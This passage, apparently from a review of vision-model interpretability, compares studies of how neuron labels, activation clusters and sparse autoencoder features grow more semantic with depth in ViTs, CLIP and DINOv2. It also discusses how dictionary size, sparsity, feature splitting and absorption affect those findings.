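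Early layers had fewer than 100 distinct labels, and late layers had about twice as many. The number of labelled neurons hardly changed, so the increase came from fewer neurons sharing the same label. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas labels in late layers usually appeared only once or twice.

Some of this increase may arise because English has more words for objects than for colours. The colour neurons in a layer can be labelled with at most 45 words, while object neurons can be labelled with 449. Two neurons that respond to different shades or arrangements of green count as one concept, but two that respond to a violin and a cello can count as two.

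Dorszewski and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on words, the visual complexity of the five images that activated each neuron most. They estimated it with ICNet, a network trained on people's ratings of 9,600 images. Average complexity rose with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last layer. DINOv2's middle layers also have more neurons for places and activities, which may explain the peak, since photographs of these tend to be busy.

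This is the complexity of the images, whereas Fel and colleagues estimated the amount of computation for ResNet50. CLIP-Dissect can't measure spatial extent because it reduces each neuron's response to one number per image.

In the same analysis of ResNet50, the middle layers had more neurons for textures, while those of the ViTs had more for objects and natural elements. The general order of concepts was still similar, even though only ResNet50 has small receptive fields in its early layers. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several nonlinear steps in either architecture.

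### Retraining on birds and blood cells

Dorszewski and colleagues tested whether depth alone determines the kind of concept, or whether further training on a new task can change it. They fine-tuned the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP on two datasets, one with 200 species of birds and one with microscope images of eight types of blood cell. In both cases, the late layers ended up with fewer distinct labels.

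After training on blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for organisms, objects and activities. A layer near the output can evidently move towards simpler concepts if the task requires them. But the pictures and everyday words used for labelling are not well suited to blood cells. A neuron that detects a certain kind of cell nucleus might well get the label "purple", so the shift towards simpler concepts may be smaller than it looks.

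Training on birds also increased the share of colours, but on average across the models it only slightly increased the share of natural elements and organisms. CLIP's late layers shifted strongly towards organisms, while DINOv2 and the supervised ViT hardly changed. DINOv2 was the most accurate of the three on birds, at 87%, followed by the supervised ViT at 84% and CLIP at 80%. The researchers think DINOv2 and the supervised ViT could already distinguish birds well and had less to learn.

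### How reliable the labels are

The threshold is each layer's own average, so it keeps about two fifths of the neurons in a layer, however many are easy to label. This makes layers easy to compare, but it means the results can't show whether neurons become more interpretable with depth. Oikarinen and Weng had suggested a fixed cutoff of 0.16. According to Dorszewski and colleagues, a fixed cutoff would give DINOv2 more concepts than the other models but would not change the results for the categories.

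Excluding the other three fifths of neurons could bias the comparison if they differ from the rest. Polysemantic neurons are especially likely to be excluded, since no single word fits most of their top 100 images. Ghiasi and colleagues found that neurons inside the MLP, where the width temporarily expands from 768 to 3,072, produced much clearer visualizations than the attention layer's 768-dimensional keys, queries and values. They suspect that the network represents too many concepts in the narrower spaces, and they saw the problem worsen in deeper layers. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled neurons after the MLP returns to a width of 768, so these may be more polysemantic than the neurons inside it. If they also become more polysemantic with depth, the labels represent late layers less well than early ones.

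Neither everyday words nor Broden's labels describe edges at particular angles. If the neurons that detect such edges are excluded or labelled with colour words, colours will look more dominant in the first layers than they are.

CLIP's own mistakes seem to weaken the trend from colours to organisms rather than create it. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, Oikarinen and Weng found the label "underwater" on a neuron that probably responds to blue, and "zebra" on one that probably responds to stripes. Network Dissection's wrong labels in InceptionV1 would have the same effect.

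Tests of label quality give different results about which layers have the best labels. Oikarinen and Weng asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each label described the ten images that activated a neuron most. For five layers of ResNet-50, from first to last, the average ratings were 3.90, 3.48, 3.41, 3.38 and 3.50. Random words averaged 2.61 across two networks. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generated new images from each label and checked whether they activated the neuron more than ordinary images did. On this test, labels for lower layers of ResNet18 generally did worse.

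Each test has a known weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that the most activating images alone can't reveal that a label is too general. If a neuron responds only to pets, for example, "animal" fits all its top images as well as "pet" does. Similarly, "red" could fit all the top images of a neuron for red edges at one angle, which might explain the high ratings in the first layer. The two scores that Kopf and colleagues used also failed at least one of the checks in that study, and image generators can have trouble depicting abstract labels such as "white objects".

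CLIP-Dissect also seems to work less well on some transformers. Kopf and colleagues measured how often an image generated from a neuron's label activated the neuron more than an ordinary image did, where 0.5 is chance. Near the output, the average was 0.78 for a supervised ViT, compared with 0.95 for both ResNet50 and a small ViT trained with DINO, DINOv2's predecessor. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.74 on the same measure for a supervised ViT and 0.76 for DINOv3, but between 0.87 and 0.90 for four ResNets. Both studies sampled neurons at random, so the labels that Dorszewski and colleagues kept should be better than average.

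Zaigrajew and colleagues also had a language model propose new labels based on how strongly a neuron responded to earlier ones. For a quarter of the late-layer neurons, the best label was not in the starting vocabulary of 1,000 ImageNet class names. A list of 20,000 words should miss fewer of the best labels, but probably still misses some.

These problems make the exact shares uncertain, but they don't easily explain the order of the categories. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found the same order, from colours and lines to semantic concepts, when people labelled SAE features by hand, so the order doesn't depend on CLIP or on single neurons.

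### Clusters instead of neurons

In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) clustered the activations of four ViTs: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO and MAE. Their method relies on neither individual neurons nor words. For each of about 316,000 ImageNet images, they averaged a square of 4 × 4 neighbouring patch tokens, which covers 64 × 64 pixels. They then compressed these vectors to 50 dimensions and identified dense regions as clusters. The algorithm determines the number of clusters and treats vectors in sparse regions as noise.

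The number of clusters increased with depth in all four models, fairly smoothly in CLIP, DINO and MAE. Between the sixth and seventh blocks of these three models, the clusters began to match ImageNet's classes much better, while their match with the patches' positions in the image fell most sharply. In the supervised ViT, the match with the classes improved suddenly at the tenth block.

Vielhaben and colleagues also placed similar clusters close together on a map and coloured them by broad categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. At the sixth block, the clusters mostly showed structures, shapes and parts of objects, and were not arranged by category. At the eleventh, CLIP, DINO and MAE had a clearly separate region for dogs and their relatives, and DINO and MAE also grouped human body parts together. The supervised ViT's map was much less organised.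 The researchers suggest that a classifier may benefit from pushing similar classes apart to avoid confusing them.

The agreement with WordNet was judged by eye, and the categories come from the label of the whole image, so a cluster of grass patches would count as "canine" if most of the photographs showed dogs. The cluster counts are also uncertain because the algorithm treated a large share of vectors as noise, and that share fell with depth. Some of the extra clusters in late layers may therefore exist only because the algorithm assigned more vectors to clusters. In the supervised ViT, the compression also became much less faithful from the eighth block onwards, which makes the sudden change at the tenth harder to trust.

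### More concepts per layer, fewer per class

Over a whole dataset, both studies found more concepts in late layers, whereas Kowal and colleagues found fewer for each class. The two kinds of count are linked by how many classes share each concept:

$$N = \frac{C\,n}{s}$$

$N$ is the number of distinct concepts in the layer, $C$ is the number of classes, $n$ is the average number of concepts per class, and $s$ is the average number of classes per concept. The formula holds because $Cn$ and $Ns$ both count the pairs of a class and a concept that belong together. An invented example with 1,000 classes shows how the two counts can move in opposite directions:

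| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts per class ($n$) | 10 | 3 |
| Classes per concept ($s$) | 100 | 15 |
| Distinct concepts in the layer ($N$) | 100 | 200 |

The total rises whenever $s$ falls by a larger factor than $n$, and there is some evidence that sharing decreases with depth. The clusters that Vielhaben and colleagues found match the ImageNet classes better in late layers, and *FaCT*'s DenseNet had proportionally fewer shared concepts in its late block. The sizes of the two trends are much less certain. The pruning rule that Kowal and colleagues used tends to produce low counts in the last layer, and the labels that Dorszewski and colleagues counted can't outnumber the roughly 320 labelled neurons in a layer. A direct test would be to learn one set of concepts per layer from images of all classes, then count the concepts in the set and how many of them each class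 activates.

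## Sparse autoencoder features at every layer of three vision transformers

Dorszewski and colleagues left out about three fifths of the neurons in each layer and could describe the rest only with everyday English words. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* studied SAE features instead of neurons and had people describe them. The researchers trained a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer of three 12-block ViTs (a supervised model, CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2). They annotated 200 features per layer, 6,600 in total. Each model therefore has eleven layers, numbered from 0 to 10, so layer 2 is presumably the output of the third block, a quarter of the way through the network.

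The SAEs were trained on every token in the residual stream, including the CLS token. Dictionary size varied between layers. Deeper layers generally needed more features, or more of them active at once, to reach the same fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

### Which features people can interpret

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. This works poorly in early layers, where a feature may be active on a single patch and the rest of the image distracts from it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore showed the most activating patches next to the images, which revealed an obvious pattern in many early features that had seemed meaningless.

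The researchers compared features with neurons in a blind test that mixed both, with 640 displays per layer. Raters judged whether each display was interpretable, answering "yes" (scored 1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). Sixteen students with no background in interpretability research repeated the task. Both groups rated features clearly more interpretable than neurons at every layer.

Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. The researchers explain this by saying that middle-layer features often represent abstract patterns that take effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. A feature with a low rating may therefore still have a consistent meaning. The display may also have contributed to the lower middle-layer ratings, because it included class labels and the classes that the feature's direction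 would favour in the network's output, which the researchers describe as especially informative for late layers.

For the annotation, they sorted features into eleven categories. Three were for leftovers: miscellaneous, polysemantic and uninterpretable. The others were:

| Category | What the activating patches or images share |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line |
| Shape | A geometric shape, such as a circle |
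| Colour | One colour, or an abrupt change of colour |
| Texture | A repeating pattern |
| Object | A concrete thing, such as the sky, a dog or a dog's nose |
| Semantic | A high-level idea that may not fit into one word |
| Background | Everything except the main object |
| Positional | A fixed place in the image, whatever it contains |

Colours and lines were most common in early layers, and objects and other semantic concepts became more common with depth. The pattern was similar in all three models. The counts include the features that nobody could interpret.

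The categories distinguish features only by semantic level. "Object" includes both the sky, which may fill half a picture, and a dog's nose, which may fill one patch, so the counts can't show whether concepts grow larger with depth or whether parts come before wholes. Small differences between neighbouring layers may also be due to chance, since a category with a true share of 20% could easily make up anywhere from 15% to 25% of a random sample of 200 features. The researchers cross-checked their annotations but acknowledge that the process is subjective. They describe the interpretability ratings as blind, but not the sorting into categories, so expectations about early and late layers could have influenced some doubtful cases.

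### Corners, curves and positions

One feature in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. A convolutional filter doesn't have this limitation because it slides across the image. Attention could combine the pieces from neighbouring patches, but this feature evidently doesn't use it.

By layer 5, halfway through the network, a feature can depend on much more context. One such feature responds to the foreheads of various animals, despite large differences in appearance. It covers a small area and has a high semantic level, but low class specificity.

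These descriptions come from looking at examples, but for curves the researchers also ran a controlled test like the one on InceptionV1. They drew curves at many angles and recorded each feature's maximum activation. Each curve detector in layer 2 of the supervised ViT responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered the full range. Curve detectors appear about a quarter of the way through this transformer and a third of the way through InceptionV1, even though the ViT has no built-in preference for local patterns.

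Some features respond to a location instead of to visual content. To find them, the researchers calculated how much a patch's position reveals about whether a feature is active:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of patches, $f_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. A feature that is active equally often at every position scores 0. With natural logarithms, a feature that is always active in the top row of a 14 × 14 grid and nowhere else scores about 0.26. Features that scored above 0.05 counted as position detectors.

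In early layers, these detectors respond to specific rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers their activation is more spread out, probably because attention mixes information from different positions, although the architecture doesn't require this. If anything, the cutoff hides some of the increase in spread, because it would exclude the most precise detectors. A feature that was always active on exactly one of 196 patches would score only 0.03.

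### Circuits that connect the layers

The paper's title refers to a method for linking features in adjacent layers. It replaces the residual stream at each layer with the SAE's features plus an error term for whatever the SAE misses. It then estimates how much a feature $u$ contributes to the network's output through a feature $d$ in the next layer:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

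The output $m$ is the score of the correct class minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The formula estimates how much $m$ would change if $u$ moved from its median to its actual value, counting only the path through $d$. The method builds a circuit backward from the last layer. It keeps the $k$ most important features there, then the $k$ features in the previous layer that contribute most to them, and so on to the first layer. To keep circuits small, it averages each feature over all tokens, which discards information about where in the image the feature was active.

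Faithfulness measures how much of the network's output a circuit $C$ can reproduce, compared with the full set of features $G$ and an empty circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports these results for 1,500 ImageNet images:

| Faithfulness (%) | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
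| SAE features chosen by the method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons chosen by the method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| SAE features chosen at random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |

Each number in the table summarises circuits of many sizes, up to one that contains every feature, so even random circuits score well above zero. The illustrated circuits have only three features per layer, and the table doesn't show how faithful circuits of that size are.

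One of these small circuits explains how the supervised ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple. Its features mainly represent green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6 and round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature appears that is active only for Granny Smiths. The features thus become more semantic and more class-specific with depth. However, the network may still represent green in the later layers, since a green feature could exist there without being among the three most important.

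Neighbouring layers of this circuit often contain nearly the same feature. For every pair of neighbouring layers, the circuit included the feature in the later layer whose direction was most similar to that of a feature in the earlier layer. This suggests that the residual stream carries some concepts forward with little change. Other features seem to combine several earlier ones. Two features in layer 3 had similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and their sum had a similarity of 0.62. But another feature in layer 3 had a similarity of 0.68 on its own, so the similarities alone are weak evidence of a combination.

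The circuit for a curve detector in layer 3 closely resembles the one in InceptionV1. Colour contrasts in layer 0 contribute to a line detector in layer 1, which contributes to a curve detector in layer 2. The layer-3 detector combines curves and lines. Similarly, two precise position detectors in layer 0 contribute to a broader one in layer 1, which helps a layer-3 feature respond to the left side of an object.

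Concepts in later layers can cover smaller regions than those in earlier layers. In DINOv2's circuit for a hare, features in layers 4 and 5 represent the animal's body. Layer 6 then has separate features for the eye, the area below it and the area between the eye and the nose, and layer 9 has one for the snout. The animal-eye features in layers 4 and 5 also appear in the circuit for a goose, so they are not specific to one class. These are the researchers' interpretations of selected images, so they can't show how common such sequences are.

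The researchers measured how much circuits overlap between images. In circuits with 100 features per layer, two images of the same class shared more features in later layers, while images of different classes continued to share few. This held for all three models and suggests that late features are more closely tied to classes. Part of the effect may come from the method, which selects features for their influence on the score of the image's class.

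### Progressions seen in example images

Other studies have trained SAEs on several layers of CLIP and described a similar progression, but with less evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced PatchSAE, an SAE trained on all tokens of a 12-layer CLIP model. PatchSAE has 49,152 features, and an L1 penalty keeps most of them inactive.

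Their main analysis covers only layer 11 (counting from 1), but it shows how varied the features in one late layer can be. To measure class specificity, they calculated each feature's label entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the feature's total activation that comes from images of class $c$. If all the activation comes from one class, the entropy is 0. If it comes equally from eight classes, the entropy is about 2.1. Among the features they could interpret, those with low entropy tended to represent a particular class, and those with high entropy a style shared by many images. One feature responded to the printed word "milk". In a comparison of two pictures of hens, a "hen" feature was active in both, while features for "yellow" and "net" were each active in only one. Even the second-last layer therefore has a feature for a colour.

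Lim and colleagues also trained SAEs on earlier layers. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest features at layer 11 represented the bridge itself, while those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The features at layer 2 were harder to interpret, possibly because PatchSAE's reference images are whole photographs with the active areas highlighted, and many early features make sense only when their most activating patches appear side by side. Although the SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, an average of about 149 features were active at layer 11 and about 299 at layer 5.

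In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a larger CLIP model with 24 layers, numbered from 0. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features each on layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22. They describe a progression from colours, positions and simple textures in early layers to objects in middle layers and whole scenes or events in late ones. Every SAE had the same number of features, so dictionary size can't explain the progression.

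The evidence for this progression is a set of example features from each layer, without counts or blind ratings. The boundary between objects and scenes is especially uncertain. The researchers chose layer 18 for their case studies because its features matched objects well, although it is about four fifths of the way through the network. Dorszewski and colleagues' counts for CLIP only partly support a late shift to scenes, since labels for activities became more common in late layers but labels for places did not.

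### Features for groups of related classes

A feature that responds to several classes may represent a broader category, such as whales, or a mixture of unrelated classes. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested which was the case using WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its classes. They trained SAEs on the CLS token at every layer of a 40-layer DINOv2.

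For each feature, they listed the set $C$ of ImageNet classes that activate it and found $h$, the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. They then calculated

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. A feature that responds to four of the five classes in a category has a coverage of 0.8. If it also responds to one unrelated class, the narrowest shared category might contain 500 classes, and the coverage would drop to 0.01. The measure is therefore harsh on features with a single exception. A second measure, the average number of steps in the hierarchy from the classes up to $h$, indicates how broad the category is.

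At layer 24, three fifths of the way through the network, most features responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. Features with high coverage became more common in later layers. Ninety features at layer 36 responded to every class in a category of several classes and to no other classes. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

These 90 features are less than 1% of the roughly 12,000 in that layer's dictionary, but they are unlikely to have arisen by chance. Over all 40 layers, 479 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original units. These counts presumably exclude features that respond to only one class, since such features always have a coverage of 1.

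Many single-class features appear at layer 24 and more features for whole categories appear later, so the results don't fit a simple progression from general to specific features. But the single-class features may be less specific than they look, because a rarely active feature might respond to only a few images that happen to belong to the same class. A feature with low coverage can also represent a clear concept. For example, a feature for stripes would respond to zebras and tigers, which are far apart in WordNet. The test is also of little use in early layers, where the CLS token contains almost no information about the image.

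### Orientation at nine depths

In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) studied a single low-level property, stripe orientation, instead of sorting features into categories. They generated striped patterns called gratings at 36 angles, varied the width and position of the stripes, and recorded the activations of ViTs trained in different ways at nine relative depths.

For every pair of gratings, they measured the difference in angle and the difference in the network's activations, averaged over patch tokens. Their main score is the correlation between the two. It is high if gratings at similar angles have similar activations and gratings at very different angles have dissimilar ones.

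In most models, this score rose in the early layers and then fell, but where it fell depended on how the model was trained. It stayed high until about 60% of the way through DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. In AIMv2, which learned by predicting its training data piece by piece, it collapsed within the first tenth of the network. In the masked autoencoder (MAE), it was still rising at the last layer, which fits with the many texture neurons that Dorszewski and colleagues found in MAE's middle layers. The angle of an edge is probably more useful for filling in missing pixels than for naming objects.

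Mohan and colleagues also trained an SAE with 2,048 features at each depth and counted how many features preferred a particular angle more strongly than chance would explain. The share of these features was largest in early layers and again fell earliest in AIMv2, while MAE had the most in late layers. They used the same dictionary size, sparsity penalty and training images for every model and depth, so these shares are easier to compare than most SAE results. But they trained each SAE on only 256 photographs, so it may have missed many features.

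Late layers still contain information about orientation, despite the decline in the similarity score. A linear decoder could predict more than 95% of the variance in orientation at every layer of every model, including layers where the score was low. Orientation can still be decoded from those layers but no longer determines which images have similar activations, much like colour in the last block of the ResNet-50 discussed earlier. The decoder had an easy task, though, because a grating contains only stripes. Decoding the angle of one edge in a crowded photograph could be much harder.

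Training seems to cause both the rise and the fall in orientation selectivity. In a 32-block CLIP-style model, the early and middle layers had more orientation-selective neurons than in an untrained copy, and the deepest layers became less selective. Model size mattered much less. In four of the five families tested, small and large versions had almost identical similarity curves when plotted against relative depth, even though the number of blocks ranged from 12 to 40. The exception was AIMv2, whose larger versions have wider layers but the same number of blocks.

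## Dictionary size and sparsity at different depths

Some of the studies in the previous section used the same SAE settings at every depth, while others chose them separately for each layer. Either approach can change how fine the features are.

### A toy layer with groups and subtypes

As a toy example, suppose a layer represents three groups of things, such as dogs, birds and cars, and each group has four equally common subtypes. Every activation is the sum of a group direction of length 1 and a subtype direction of length 0.5, and all fifteen directions are perpendicular to one another. Each activation then has a squared length of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

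With three features and *k* = 1, an SAE does best by learning one feature per group, pointing to the average of the group's four subtypes. The squared distance from a subtype to this average is 0.25 × ¾ = 0.1875, so the reconstruction error is 0.1875/1.25 = 15% of the squared length. The FVU, which divides by the variance around the mean instead, would be 21%. With twelve features and *k* = 1, the SAE can learn one feature per subtype and reconstruct every subtype perfectly, but no feature represents dogs in general. With fifteen features and *k* = 2, it can learn one feature for each group and one for each subtype.

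| Subtype length | Features | *k* | Squared length missed | What the features can stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 15% | Groups |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1 | 0% | Subtypes |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2 | 0% | Groups and subtypes |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.7% | Groups |

The last row changes the layer instead of the SAE. If the subtype directions have a length of only 0.1, three features are almost enough for reconstruction, even though the layer still distinguishes all twelve subtypes. The dictionary size needed for a layer therefore depends on what the layer encodes and how strongly. The sparsity level affects whether the SAE learns broad features as well as narrow ones. Even with *k* = 2, it may not learn the broad ones, because twelve subtype features would also reconstruct everything and leave three features unused.

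The settings also determine how often features are active. A TopK SAE uses *k* of its *f* features for each activation, so the average feature is active on *k*/*f* of all activations, which is a third in the first row and a twelfth in the second. If a researcher uses the same *k* and *f* at every layer, this average does not change with depth, whatever the network has learned. Depth can then affect only what the features represent and how much their individual frequencies vary around the average.

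### How many features each layer needs

To choose their settings, the researchers behind *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained SAEs with many combinations of *f* and *k* on each layer of their three ViTs. They then fitted the reconstruction error with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for language models:

$$L(f,k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_f \log f + \gamma \log k \log f\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \log k\big)$$

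The six constants $\alpha$, $\beta_k$, $\beta_f$, $\gamma$, $\zeta$ and $\eta$ come from the fit. The formula explained at least 99% of the variance in the error at every layer of all three models. It is easier to read when written with powers:

$$L(f,k) = e^{\alpha}\, k^{\beta_k}\, f^{\,\beta_f + \gamma \log k} + e^{\zeta}\, k^{\eta}$$

The first term normally shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate that depends on *k*. The second term doesn't contain *f*, so a larger dictionary can't remove that error. Such an error is plausible if a token combines many concepts. A patch might have a colour, a texture, a position and a place on an object, and a code with only two active features would need a separate feature for each common combination.

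Solving the formula for *f* gives the dictionary size needed to reach a target error $L^*$:

$$f = \left(\frac{L^* - e^{\zeta} k^{\eta}}{e^{\alpha} k^{\beta_k}}\right)^{1/(\beta_f + \gamma \log k)}$$

If *k* is so small that the second term alone exceeds the target, no dictionary is large enough. Otherwise, the formula gives a curve of dictionary sizes and *k* values that meet the target, where a larger dictionary allows a smaller *k*. The researchers drew this curve for an FVU of 0.15 at each layer. Deeper layers generally needed more features, a larger *k*, or both, although the last two layers needed fewer features. The paper describes the deeper layers as needing "higher sparsity", but this refers to a higher *k*, which means more active features and a less sparse code.

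The researchers think that deeper layers need more because they encode more complex information, and that the last two may need less because they are so close to the output. Parts of the curves are extrapolations beyond the SAEs the researchers trained. The curves also measure reconstruction, not granularity. In the toy layer, more groups, more subtypes per group or longer subtype directions would require a larger dictionary, and several things occurring at once would require a larger *k*. Only some of these changes would make the layer's concepts finer.

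The same researchers recorded how often each feature was active. In many intermediate layers, the features fell into two clusters, one active often and the other rarely, so the average frequency for such a layer may not describe either cluster well.

### One SAE design, two opposite trends

Järve and colleagues used SAEs mainly to follow features through training, but they also measured each layer's label entropy, which is low when features respond to few classes. In their ViT-Tiny trained on ImageNet, entropy was higher in the late layers, so late features looked less class-specific than early ones. In a second ViT-Tiny, trained on Mixed 10, a set of ImageNet pictures sorted into ten broad classes, entropy was lower in the late layers.

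The SAEs had the same settings in both cases, with 960 features and an average of 32 active per image. Järve and colleagues suspect that this dictionary was too small for ImageNet, since 960 features can't include one for each of 1,000 classes. The share *k*/*f* makes the problem worse than that comparison suggests, as some arithmetic with their settings shows:

| | ImageNet | Mixed 10 |
|---|---|---|
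| Classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Test images | 50,000 | 2,700 |
| Test images per class | 50 | 270 |
| Test images that activate the average feature | 1,667 | 90 |
| Layers with higher label entropy | Late | Early |

The average feature on ImageNet is active on as many images as there are in 33 classes, while on Mixed 10 the images that activate the average feature could all come from one class. Some ImageNet features can still be specific if they are active much less often than average, or if they respond mostly to one class and only weakly to others. But making one-class features typical would require a much larger dictionary, a smaller *k*, or both.

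Dictionary size doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the limit is the same at every depth and early features such as colours would probably be unspecific anyway. For a shortage of dictionary entries to make late features even less specific, it must affect late layers more, perhaps because they separate more classes than the dictionary has entries. Järve and colleagues didn't test this by varying the dictionary size. The two experiments also differ in the network's training, the number of test images and the breadth of the classes, and these differences may have reversed the trend instead.

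### Feature splitting and absorption

When a dictionary for the toy layer grows from three features to twelve, four subtype features replace each group feature, which is called feature splitting. Similarly, when Kowal and colleagues raised the number of clusters for police vans in VGG16, new, finer concepts appeared at the same layer.

Splitting can divide a concept into components instead of subtypes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bird's "striped belly", which may split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. They compared SAE features with human-labelled attributes in bird photographs, matching each attribute either to one feature or to a combination of up to three. Combinations matched better for all four SAE types they tested. Counting only the best single feature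 can therefore make a concept seem absent when the dictionary represents it across several features.

Absorption is a different problem, in which a broad feature stays in the dictionary but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover because narrower features respond to them instead. Chanin and colleagues first described this in language models, where a feature for words that start with S was inactive on certain words that start with S. They also found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew, according to *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

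The toy layer shows why training can lead to absorption. Suppose the dictionary has a "dog" feature and a "spaniel" feature. If the "spaniel" feature contains only the subtype direction, encoding a spaniel takes both features. If it contains the sum of the dog and subtype directions, encoding a spaniel takes only that feature, which makes the code sparser without losing accuracy. The "dog" feature then responds to every dog except spaniels. Because of the SAE, a researcher who measured the "dog" feature's class specificity would find it narrower than the concept that the network represents.

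Zhang and colleagues calculated when the opposite happens and the subtypes disappear into one group feature, which they also call absorption. Their setting resembles the toy layer, except that several subtypes of a group can be present at once. Suppose *m* subtypes are present, each subtype direction has length *a*, and training adds a penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature. Using one feature per subtype costs $\lambda m$ and leaves no error. Using only the group feature costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $a^2 m$. The group feature is cheaper if the penalty exceeds

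$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2 m}{m-1}$$

With two subtypes present, this threshold is 0.5 if the subtype directions have length 0.5, and 0.02 if they have length 0.1. An SAE with a penalty of 0.1 would achieve a lower loss with subtype features in the first case and group features in the second. If two layers of a network differed in this way, the same penalty could produce fine features at one depth and coarse features at the other, even though both layers distinguish the same subtypes. With only one subtype present, the formula has no finite value, because a subtype feature then always gives a lower loss if the dictionary has room for it.

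In 30 synthetic settings, the threshold was within 15% of the point at which the group feature gave a lower loss for at least half the samples. Actual TopK SAEs, which have a fixed *k* instead of a penalty, came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also found the expected pattern in SAEs for a small language model, but they didn't test image models. The calculation compares only two simple strategies, and a trained SAE can mix them.

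### SAEs that learn coarse and fine features together

Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are one attempt to keep broad features in a large dictionary. In the version by Bussmann and colleagues, the features have a fixed order, and each of several groups at the start of the list has to reconstruct the activation without the features that follow. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, give the reconstruction loss as

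$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \big\lVert \hat{x}_{1:l_j} - x \big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:l_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $l_j$ features only. In the toy layer, let the first level have three features and the second all fifteen, with *k* = 2. If the first three stand for groups, they miss 15% of the squared length on their own. If they stand for one subtype from each group, they miss 27%. Both dictionaries can reconstruct everything with all fifteen features, so an ordinary SAE has no reason to end up with one rather than the other, but the Matryoshka loss is lower for the one with groups.

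In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) tested whether the levels correspond to a hierarchy that people use. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 1,536 features on CLIP's representations of iNaturalist photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. The levels ended at 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and computed the average depth, in the biological tree, of the closest ancestor shared by each pair. A greater depth means the feature responds to a narrower group of organisms.

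The averages for the five levels were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Features at later levels are generally narrower, but the differences are modest. The first level is out of order, though it has only three features. The top images for those three tend to come from the same biological class, such as birds, which is narrower than the kingdoms they were supposed to match. The levels therefore rank features roughly by breadth but don't reproduce the human hierarchy.

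Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on patch tokens from CLIP's final layer, after smoothing them so that similar patches had similar vectors. They then looked for pairs of features in which a broader "parent" is active on nearly all patches where a narrower "child" is active. A "turtle" feature could have "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" as children. The first child is more class-specific than its parent, and the second covers a smaller part of the image, so a single hierarchy can mix two measures of granularity. Absorption would hide such pairs, because an absorbed parent is inactive where its child is active.

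*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the same name for a different method. Its SAE can choose from the whole dictionary at every level, and the levels differ in *k*. Training adds up the errors of separate reconstructions that use the single most active feature, the top two, the top four, and so on. On CLIP's summary vectors for ImageNet images, two versions of this SAE had an FVU of 0.007 and 0.002, compared with 0.172 for a TopK SAE with *k* = 64 and 0.011 for one with *k* = 256. However, their codes were much less sparse, with about 17% and 25% of the features active.

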